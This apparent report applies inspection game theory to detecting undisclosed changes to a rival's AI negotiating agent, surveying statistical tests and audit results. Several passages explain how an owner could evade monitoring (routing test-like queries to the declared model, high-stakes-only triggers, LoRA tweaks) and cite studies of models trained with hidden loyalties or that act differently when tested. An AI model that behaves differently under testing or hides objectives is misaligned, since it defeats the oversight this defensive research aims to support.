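# Inspection games for testing a rival's AI agent for undisclosed changes

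## The owner, the rival and the agent that is supposed not to change

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party may gain by breaking a rule and another, which cannot watch everything, decides how much to check. Game theorists developed such models for arms control in the 1960s and later applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. A newer application is to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can negotiate, buy and sell without a person approving each step. A company can announce how its agent behaves and later change the agent without disclosing it. A rival cannot see inside the agent, so it can only send messages, read the replies and judge whether they still come from the agent the company described.

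Suppose a firm sells machine parts through such an agent and announces that the agent refuses any price below $100 a part and accepts any price of $100 or more. A manufacturer that buys 250 parts a day plans around this. It stops offering $95, sets its own prices on the assumption that parts cost $100, and drops its second supplier. The seller can now profit by secretly raising or lowering the agent's minimum price. If it raises the minimum to $104, the manufacturer, which has customers waiting and no other supplier, pays $1,000 a day more. If it instead lets the agent accept $96 whenever the manufacturer is about to walk away, it saves orders it would have lost. The manufacturer still believes the minimum is $100, so on all its other orders it keeps offering $100 for parts it could have bought for $96.

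The seller here is the owner, which deploys the agent and could secretly change it. The buyer is the tester, the rival that deals with the agent and pays to test it. The inspection literature mostly calls the owner the operator or inspectee, and the tester the inspector.

### Why an announced agent can bind its owner, and when it cannot

The classic explanation for why a seller would give up its freedom to bargain is that a party that visibly cannot concede forces the other side to do so. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Merely saying that he will pay no more would not convince the seller. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who sees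 the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A bargaining agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling's conditions were that the agent's instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and that the opposite party must be able to see both the instructions and their inflexibility. He also pointed out that such arrangements can fail, because the seller of the house could find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

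An AI agent on its owner's servers meets neither condition by itself, because the owner can rewrite its instructions in minutes and the rival cannot read them.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example of how hiding a delegate's contract can weaken a commitment. Two people divide $6. The first offers the second either $1 or $5, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, the second accepts $1 rather than get nothing, so the first offers $1. Now suppose the second hires a tough delegate, whose contract pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the first person can read the contract, he offers $5. If he cannot, he has to guess whether the contract is tough or a weak one that pays for accepting any offer. A low offer earns him $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while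 a high offer earns him $1 from either. The low offer is therefore the better bet once he puts the chance of a weak delegate above one in five, so even modest suspicion can undo the commitment.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined in general whether contracts that outsiders cannot see can commit anyone. They cannot if everybody knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and if the agent and its principal have the same preferences over income and effort. In that case, the equilibria of the game (the pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) lead to the same outcomes as they would without the contracts. Katz expects that these conditions typically fail, and then clauses meant to motivate the agent or to share risk can commit it as a side effect. There seems to be less scope for this with an AI agent, which draws no wage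 and needs no insurance against lost income.

Seeing the commitment imperfectly may not be enough either. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second party observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. A buyer that is certain what the seller has done will dismiss any odd observation as noise, so the seller has no reason to keep the commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the parties randomise, and its outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

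*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which unseen delegation helps the party that delegates, even though that party could have played the game itself. Whether it helps depends on whether the delegate follows instructions or responds to incentives, whether the dealings repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. Koçkesen and Ok add that if the other side sees that somebody has paid to hire a delegate, it may infer that the contract is tough, since a weak one would have been a waste of money. This inference is weak for AI agents, which companies also deploy because they are fast and cheap. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that principal and delegate do not renegotiate once the game has begun, and a secret change to an AI agent breaks that assumption.

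So the seller's announcement is credible only to the extent that the buyer can check it. Testing from outside lets the buyer partly check it, but takes resources and sometimes gives wrong results.

### What counts as quiet retuning

Quiet retuning is an undisclosed change by the owner to the agent's weights, instructions or settings that alters how the agent acts towards the tester. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The instructions are mainly the system prompt, a text the model receives before every conversation. Settings are everything else, such as numerical precision, access to tools, and the rules that decide which model answers which request. A change counts whatever the owner intended, because nobody can tell the owner's intention from the agent's replies.

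Some cases strain this definition, and working through them shows what the two parties have to agree on beforehand.

A security patch might add a filter against messages that smuggle commands into a negotiation. This is not retuning if the agent's floor and concessions stay the same. But if the filter also rejects unusual but honest offers, the agent is treating the buyer differently. An undisclosed patch with that effect counts as retuning, even when there is a good reason for it. The owner will often have a fair objection to publishing the details of a patch, but it can still announce that it made one and when.

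**Compression to save cost.** *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might bill for a large model such as Llama-3.1-405B while running the 70B version, which has about a sixth of the parameters. It might also run a heavily quantised copy, with weights stored at lower numerical precision. The provider wants to save memory and computing costs and may not care how the agent bargains. But the smaller model may concede earlier or lose track of a long negotiation. If it does, the substitution counts as a change, though the owner may not know about it.

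**A new system prompt** is the clearest case of a change, although the weights stay exactly the same. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt can quickly alter an AI's behaviour without a full update of the model. Changing "never go below $100" to "never go below $104" is enough to retune the agent.

**Sending 10% of requests to another model.** This changes the agent, even though the declared model still answers the other 90%, because the agent is the whole arrangement the buyer deals with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes this generally, as a routing function that sets the probability of substitution for each request. The function may depend on the request's wording and on past dealings. A provider could send anything that looks like a test to the declared model, so the tester's queries need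 to resemble ordinary traffic.

**Drift through the agent's own memory.** Many agents keep notes on past dealings and read them back later. After fifty negotiations, the notes may record that this buyer usually gives way on the third day, so the agent holds out longer. This is not quiet retuning, because the owner has changed nothing, but the buyer still faces a harder agent than it planned for, and a test would flag the change. If the owner writes such notes into the memory, that is quiet retuning, because it changes the agent's instructions. The case is awkward when the owner foresees the drift and lets it happen. The parties can deal with that only by agreeing in advance on what the memory may hold, or on clearing it before each negotiation.

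**A change that is active only when the stakes are high.** The agent keeps to $100 on ordinary orders and holds out for $104 on orders above a million dollars. It counts as retuned from the day the owner installs this condition, even if no large order comes for months. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in two products. Volkswagen diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode during it. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them later, after a firmware update with a built-in delay of several months. If a tester never places an order above a million dollars, this change is in its blind spot, the set of retunings that its tests miss however often it repeats them.

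These cases rule out the simplest reading of "unchanged", that the agent today is the same object as the agent last month. Statistical work generally starts from that reading. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) writes θ₀ for the model's parameters when the user first takes a baseline and θ₁ for the parameters at the time of the test, and asks whether θ₀ = θ₁. This is a sensible engineering question, but strict identity is far too much for one company to promise another. The paper notes that outputs can also shift with the choice of graphics chip, the version of the chip's software or the way a compiler optimises the code, so an owner that promised strict identity would break the promise during routine maintenance.

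The owner can reasonably promise to stay within a set C of permitted configurations. The tester then has to determine whether θ₁ lies in C, where θ now stands for everything that shapes the replies, including the prompt and routing. The parties can describe C by its components, specifying the weights, the prompt and a minimum precision, and ruling out any other model behind the same address. Or they can describe it by behaviour, for instance a floor that stays between $99 and $101. A tester outside the system can directly check only the behavioural description.

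The size of C matters to both sides. A tolerance of one dollar lets the seller take an extra $250 a day from a buyer of 250 parts without breaking any promise. But if C is very narrow, harmless maintenance falls outside it, and the buyer accuses a seller that has gained nothing. Even with a sensible C, a test built on a single baseline may flag a move from one permitted configuration to another. The tester should therefore draw its baseline from several permitted configurations, if the owner will make them available.

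### Changes that users were not told about

Undisclosed change is a practical concern. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three incidents in which, according to Chauvin and colleagues, rogue employees or bad updates put modified system prompts into service.

In May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a question about a baseball player's salary prompted such remarks. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company published this explanation after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide'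 Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also conceded that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts.

The July incident began when an update to another part of the code brought outdated instructions back into Grok's prompt on the evening of July 7. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to the company's statement, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

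Users noticed the Grok changes quickly because the output was public and grotesque. Subtler faults in Anthropic's Claude models lasted much longer. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded Claude's responses and stayed undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. During that time, thousands of paying users with every reason to care about quality were in effect testing the model. A floor that moves from $100 to $104 looks more like the Claude faults than the Grok changes.

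By their own accounts, neither company altered a model to gain an advantage over a counterparty. The incidents are good evidence that an owner can retune a model quietly and that ordinary use is a poor way to detect small changes. They provide little evidence of how often an owner with a motive would retune one quietly. The May incident suggests that an owner's internal controls cannot replace outside testing, since one person with access defeated them.

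### Inspection games

Once the owner has a motive, the problem is no longer purely statistical. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define an inspection game as a model in which one party, the Inspectorate, verifies that another, the Operator, keeps to agreed or legal rules. The Inspectorate has limited resources, so it can verify compliance only partially. The Operator may have an interest in violating the rules, and the analysis has to assume that it would do so strategically, choosing the time and manner with the inspection in mind. Examples include ticket checks on trains and inspections of nuclear plants.

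Avenhaus and Krieger separate this from two neighbouring problems, one of which is quality control, where nobody acts strategically. A factory that samples its light bulbs for defects can assume that the bulbs work the same way whether or not they are being inspected. Most work on detecting changes in AI models is quality control of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, aim to keep false positives and missed changes low at little cost, whatever the origin of the change. Such tests suit faults like Anthropic's, but their average success rate may overstate how well they work against an owner that knows the tests and picks the change they are least likely to catch.

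The other related problem is the search for a lawful evader, such as a submarine trying to escape a destroyer in war. The submarine hides strategically but breaks no rule by doing so, and the destroyer is trying to find it, not to make it obey a rule. Part of any negotiation resembles this. A seller is entitled to conceal the lowest price it would accept, and it enters an inspection game only if it makes a statement about its agent that the buyer relies on.

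The purpose of inspection is therefore to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", which Avenhaus and Krieger take from a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector that catches many violators has failed in one respect, because they were not deterred. In the case of the seller and the buyer, deterrence means that the owner gains no more from retuning the agent than from leaving it alone.

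Research on inspection games began with the nuclear test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase from roughly 1961 to 1968, when researchers studied how to inspect such a treaty and gave less thought to measurement error. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, modelled an inspector who can make fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. Michael Maschler showed a few years later that an inspector can do better by announcing an inspection plan in advance and committing to it. Statistics became central after 1968 because inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide from imprecise measurements whether nuclear material was missing from a plant's accounts. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the resulting framework as an extension of statistical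 hypothesis testing to data that the inspected party can manipulate. A buyer testing an AI agent is in much the same position, since the owner controls every reply the buyer receives.

### Payoffs, mixed strategies and two kinds of error

A game in this sense consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome, which is a number for how much that outcome is worth to them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example close to the subject of this report. Alice is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and its AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If she trusts Bobble and it has instructed the AI to cheat, she loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, nobody gains or loses. She can also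 hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out for certain what it will do.

No fixed pair of choices that includes trust is stable here. If Alice always paid for the simulation, Bobble would never cheat. But if Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would gain by cheating. A pair of mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities, can be stable. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues calculate, Bobble cheats with probability 7%, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly.

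Honesty always earns Bobble $25,000. Cheating earns it $150,000 in the one case in six when Alice does not simulate, which also averages $25,000. Alice expects $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Since neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The game also has worse equilibria, in which Bobble cheats with high probability and Alice, expecting this, declines without simulating.

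Alice's programmer is never wrong, but real tests of an AI agent can be, because the agent's replies vary from one occasion to the next and the tester sees only a sample. A round of tests is one batch of queries or trial dealings that ends in a verdict of "changed" or "not changed". The detection probability, d, is the chance that a round flags an agent that the owner has retuned, so a retuned agent goes undetected with probability 1 − d. The false-alarm probability, a, is the chance that a round flags an agent that the owner has left alone. For a given batch of queries, the tester can usually raise d only by accepting a higher a. A buyer that treats every odd reply as evidence of a change will catch more retunings but also accuse more honest sellers.

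### Published models that come close

The closest published model is in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026). One player deploys an altered model in place of a reference model and collects a reward from every response. The other player, a monitor, runs a statistical test on the responses as they arrive, with a fixed limit on false alarms. When the test flags the model, the deployment ends and the first player keeps the reward collected so far. In equilibrium, the first player chooses the alteration with the highest reward per unit of statistical distinguishability. An alteration with a larger reward per response can yield less in total if the test detects it much sooner.

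That idea applies directly to the seller, which may prefer $101 for a year to $110 for a week. However, the formal model cannot show whether monitoring deters cheating. The monitor spends only time on observation, and the cheating player suffers no penalty beyond the end of the deployment. Harris and colleagues also assume that some alteration brings a positive reward and that the unaltered AI model brings a negative one, so the cheating player always does better by altering it.

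In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, testing reduces the tester's payoff, and detected cheating earns nothing. But their test never errs, and the game ends after one encounter, so there is no delay between a change and its discovery. In the evaluation game that Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues sketched in 2025, the strategic player is the AI system itself, which may or may not be able to tell a test from real use. That game has no owner who retunes the system.

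Other recent papers cover some of the remaining parts of the problem. *ReplayAudit* (2026) models a customer that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model and spot-checks the records of the work. For a single act of cheating to have a negative expected payoff, the ratio of the enforceable loss to the gain must exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of detection. If the customer checks ten of 200 items and only one is bad, p is 5% and the loss must be more than 19 times the gain. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that checks whether an AI company has deleted people's data from a model. More intensive auditing detects more but costs more, and the company risks a fine. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two governments that have agreed to pause AI development, and uses each government's gain from cooperation to derive a ceiling on what it will pay for verification.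 *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an auditor that checks an AI system that solves problems, and credits the older literature for its mixed-equilibrium formula.

None of these combines, in one model, an owner that makes a statement about its agent, a rival that relies on that statement, tests that cost money and are sometimes wrong, a delay before detection, and a penalty after it. No such model seems to have appeared in print by early December 2026. The parts all exist separately, and most are decades old.

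### A running example

The parts seller and its buyer provide a test case for the assembled model. Each round lasts ten days, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. The figures are invented to make the calculations easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | owner's gain from a retuning that stays undetected for the round (g = 1 a day) | 10 |
| P | penalty: everything the owner loses when the tester detects a retuning | 40 |
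| c | tester's cost for one round of tests | 1 |
| L | tester's loss from a retuning that stays undetected for the round | 20 |
| d | detection probability of one round of tests | 0.8 |
| a | false-alarm probability of one round of tests | 0.05 |

The gain is the extra $4 on each of 250 parts a day for ten days. The buyer loses twice as much, because it overpays by that amount and loses the same amount again through plans that went wrong, such as products it priced too low. Retuning therefore destroys value as well as moving it from one firm to the other. The penalty includes all the consequences of detection, such as a refund, a contractual fine and lost orders.

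With d = 0.8, a retuned agent goes undetected in one round in five. With a = 0.05, a buyer that tests in all 36 full rounds of a year should expect almost two false alarms against a seller that has not retuned its agent. Both figures apply only to a particular pairing of test and change. A batch of queries with a 0.8 chance of detecting a $4 rise on every order would be much less likely to detect a $4 rise on one order in ten, and the seller chooses between those two retunings.

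## What one round of tests can reveal

After a round of tests, the buyer must decide whether the seller has changed the agent. Because the agent's replies vary, the buyer first chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability a and sets the threshold for a "changed" verdict to match. The detection probability d then depends on how many replies the buyer collects and how far the change has shifted them.

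### How many replies it takes

Suppose the buyer tests the agent by negotiating for parts and recording the price agreed. It knows the average price from long experience, and single negotiations vary around that average with a standard deviation of $8. Let δ be the shift in the average divided by this standard deviation, so a $4 rise gives δ = 0.5. If the buyer runs n separate negotiations, then approximately

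d = Φ(δ√n − q)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and q is the cut-off for the tolerated false alarms (1.64 when a is 0.05). With 25 negotiations, δ√n is 2.5 and d is 0.80, which is the pair of values in the running example. If the buyer tolerates only 1% false alarms, the same 25 negotiations detect the rise with probability 0.57. If it tolerates 20%, they detect it with probability 0.95.

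The prices are invented, but Chauvin and colleagues proved that the best possible test for a small change to a language model follows a formula of the same form as this one. In their version, δ is the size of the change to the model's parameters multiplied by a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is high when the change strongly affects the probability of each reply, and low when the replies are already very random.

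Applied to the parts seller with a = 0.05, the formula gives these detection probabilities:

| Trial negotiations | $4 rise on every order | $2 rise on every order | $4 rise on one order in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 400 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 2,500 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.80 |

Halving the change quadruples the number of negotiations the buyer needs. If the change affects only one order in ten, the average moves by only 40 cents and the buyer needs a hundred times the original number. With 25 negotiations, the buyer would flag a seller who does this 8% of the time, hardly more often than an honest one.

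### Comparing text with earlier text

Most published tests compare text, not prices. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service under test and one from a trusted source, which can be the same service at an earlier date. The test counts how often two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. It reports a difference if replies match less often between the two sets than within each set.

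The test used 25 prompts, an average of ten replies to each and a false-alarm probability of 5%. Its median detection probability was 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked, but it was much weaker against a mild reduction in numerical precision. It also detected further training on computer code, even though its prompts were Wikipedia passages, so a change made for one purpose can show up in unrelated text. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

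Even at a dollar per audit, the cost adds up if the tester repeats it every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method based on log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", requests one token and compares the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs 14 cents a year, against $146 for the version of the model-equality test used for comparison. The method also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the model-equality test detected deletion only when half the weights were gone. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

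### Inputs on which two answers are nearly tied

In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from the text alone. Before a language model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities using a setting called temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one are e^(g/τ) to 1, where τ is the temperature. At a low temperature the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, unless another token has nearly the same score. The researchers call an input that produces such a near tie a border input.

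Suppose a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.02 between two tied tokens. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's share rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a tester would need thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 88%, and a few dozen replies are enough. If one token was already far ahead, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature, because the model would give the same answer every time before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero for an input with a single top token, and grows without limit for a tied input under almost any change to the parameters.

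Exact ties occur in deployed models, although they should practically never occur among real numbers. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to small fluctuations in how servers process requests.

In the set-up stage, the tester sends many very short inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. On most of the services the researchers tried, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record which answers it gets and how often.

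In the detection stage, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the record. With so few samples, reporting a change whenever a recorded answer fails to appear would cause far too many false alarms. If an unchanged agent is equally likely to give either of two answers to each input, its three answers to an input will all agree a quarter of the time, so at least one of the five inputs would set off the alarm in 76% of rounds. All five inputs would give three identical answers in only about one round in a thousand. For their measurements, the researchers therefore averaged the difference between the old and new answers over the five inputs and set a threshold on the average.

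They searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and mostly chose the cheapest offers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints when they tried up to 1,000 inputs on each, and on 76% when they tried up to 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that reason before they answer. The search failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so the tester has to search again for each agent.

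In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. On one of these, the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one, which its public changelog confirmed.

Hourly testing with this method costs $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, it had a ROC AUC (the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one) of 0.90. The next-best method that sees only text scored 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

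If the test scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 would correspond to a detection probability of only about 0.57 at a 5% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, the running example's detection probability of 0.8 would require an AUC of 0.96. This conversion is rough because the 0.90 averages over changes of very different sizes.

The changes came from a benchmark named TinyChange, which alters small open models by further training, by deleting weights or by adding random noise to them. The border-input test still scored 0.87 after a single step of ordinary training. Training with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, is harder to detect. Every method did poorly at detecting it in the 2025 experiments with log probabilities, apparently because it changes the model so little. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA made about as much change as one step of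 ordinary training. An owner retuning an agent quietly could well choose LoRA just because it is cheaper, though the owner would probably train the agent more heavily than the benchmark does.

TinyChange does not include changes to the system prompt. Changing "never go below $100" to "never go below $104" would probably disturb a tie, but so would an honest update to the date or stock list in the same prompt.

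### Tests that use a copy of the claimed model

If the tester has the weights of the model that the owner claims to use, it can check the service's replies against that model. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* gets one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. It scores each reply by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall, then ranks the service's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, and a standard statistical test flags departures from that pattern.

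The researchers averaged the detection probability as the share of substituted replies rose from zero to 100%. This average ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 for copies quantised to 4 bits per weight. It was 0.05 for two of three models quantised to 8 bits, no better than the false-alarm rate. For hidden system prompts designed to override the model's safety training, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Such prompts change the tone of almost every reply, but a new minimum price does not.

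All these figures assume that an honest service runs the model exactly as the tester does. In practice, honest providers choose their own temperature, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. The tester therefore has to allow for every permitted configuration and set the threshold high enough that even the most unusual one passes. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this situation.

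The local model computes the surprise of every token in each reply, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The test subtracts the surprise expected at that point in the text, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation. A typical reply therefore scores near zero, and a score above 3 marks a reply that the claimed model would rarely write.

Next, the test fits one temperature to the whole batch, choosing the value that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all replies together, and this step removes most of that shift. If a substitute model answers only some requests, a few replies remain surprising at any temperature.

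Finally, the test counts the replies that still score above 3. To learn how many an honest service might produce, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 permitted configurations. For each configuration, the tester finds the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For Qwen3.8-27B with long replies, the threshold was five out of 200.

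The false-alarm probability never exceeded 0.069 on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. A round of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time. To measure detection, the researchers mixed real replies from substitute models into replies from the claimed model. The table gives the detection probability at 200 requests for some of the combinations they tried.

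| Claimed model and reply length | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | previous Qwen release, outside provider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | previous Qwen release, outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | previous Qwen release, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
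| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | smaller Gemma model | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | smaller Gemma model | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across all 16 combinations, the median detection probability at 10% substitution was 0.99. It was zero when the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not change that. When an outside provider served the same release, the test detected it 69% of the time, so the difference presumably lies in how the two platforms run the model. The median is a fair guide for a customer worried about careless providers, but a buyer should expect something closer to the worst case if the seller can try out several substitutes in private.

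Mei and colleagues also ran the rank-based test and the model-equality test with thresholds raised to cover the same permitted configurations. With short replies and 200 requests, both tests had zero probability of detecting 10% substitution by the main substitute for each model. Their published success depends on knowing how an honest service would run the model. Likewise, the more configurations a seller and buyer agree to permit, the larger a forbidden change has to be before a test can distinguish it from the permitted ones.

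Leaving configurations out also has a drawback, because the test can then flag honest endpoints. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the permitted set, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own honest endpoint in 27% of rounds.

### What a rival can use

A company that sells access to a model usually names the model and lets customers set its temperature, but a rival's bargaining agent may offer only a chat window or an e-mail address. The tests above differ in what they require from the agent.

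| Test | What the tester needs besides the replies | Is it available for a rival's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-equality test | a trusted set of replies to the same prompts | yes, if the tester collected them before the change |
| Log-probability tracking | log probabilities | rarely |
| Border inputs | temperature near zero and sight of the first token | rarely |
| Rank-based test and API-TAIL | the weights of the claimed model | only if the agent runs on an open model |

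Even an open model is of limited help, because a seller has good reason to keep its agent's system prompt secret. One endpoint in the API-TAIL trial openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of rounds with short replies and 99% with long ones. A buyer without the agent's prompt would probably see similar alarms from the first day. The methods in *DiFR* (2025) need still more from the owner, because they compare the service's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed.

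The remaining option is to compare the agent with its own past behaviour. The model-equality test does this, but it assumes that the agent treats each prompt as new. An agent that remembers earlier dealings may answer the same message differently the second time. If the tester sends the same 25 unusual messages every week, the agent's owner can also easily recognise them.

### A change in text and a change in conduct

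The buyer cares about the price the agent will accept, which the text tests do not measure. Many changes in text do not harm the buyer. In their 2025 work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply. A buyer in that position knows that something has changed but has no evidence that the seller has broken its promise.

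A model's conduct can also change while its ordinary text stays almost the same. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to serve one person's interests under a narrow condition and to behave normally otherwise. The trained behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. On ordinary chat, each token provided on average less than 0.006 nats of evidence for telling a trained model from the original.

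Even a difference this small is detectable in theory. For the 7-billion-parameter model it was 0.0043 nats, and a rough calculation suggests that about 700 tokens of ordinary text would give d = 0.8 at a = 0.05. But to do that well, a tester would need the exact probabilities that both models assign to every token, and no rival has them. The tester would also learn only that the weights had changed. If the owner leaves the weights alone and adds a rule outside the model, such as one that overrides the agent's answer on very large orders, ordinary text does not change at all.

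The alternative is to test the agent's behaviour directly. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each reply from 0 to 1 for some behaviour and test whether the distribution of scores has shifted by more than a chosen tolerance. The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each batch of replies that the new scores differ from the old ones. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the tester can check the results after every batch and report a change as soon as the gambler has $20.

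The researchers tested for toxic language in three models whose safety training they had removed by further training. The test detected almost 80% of the least altered versions of a Llama model within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. For the parts buyer, the score could be the agreed price on a fixed scale, with a tolerance that lets a minimum between $99 and $101 pass. A new graphics chip would then not set off an alarm unless it affected the price.

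### Detection rates for hidden conduct

No published study seems to report how often a test catches a negotiating agent whose owner has secretly changed its minimum price. Recent benchmarks measure how such agents bargain, which is useful for designing the test. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) hides the other side's limit and urgency from a buying agent, which has to infer them from offers, timing and messages. A tester has to infer the agent's minimum price in the same way, because even an honest negotiator won't reveal it when asked.

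*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses a scripted opponent that always responds the same way to the same moves. A tester can therefore replay a negotiation with one sentence added or removed and see how that sentence affects the price. A buyer could replay one script before and after a suspected retuning, so that none of the variation comes from the buyer's side.

But the parts buyer could miss a small rise if it runs too few replays. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 2,160 negotiations between agents, but only 15 for each combination of nine models and 16 conditions. If the buyer ran 15 negotiations before a change and 15 after, it would have at least a 0.8 probability of detecting a rise only if the rise was about $7 or more.

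Audits for hidden objectives come closest to measuring how often tests detect hidden conduct. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, which a rival is unlikely to allow. For the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged over all tools was 22.2%.

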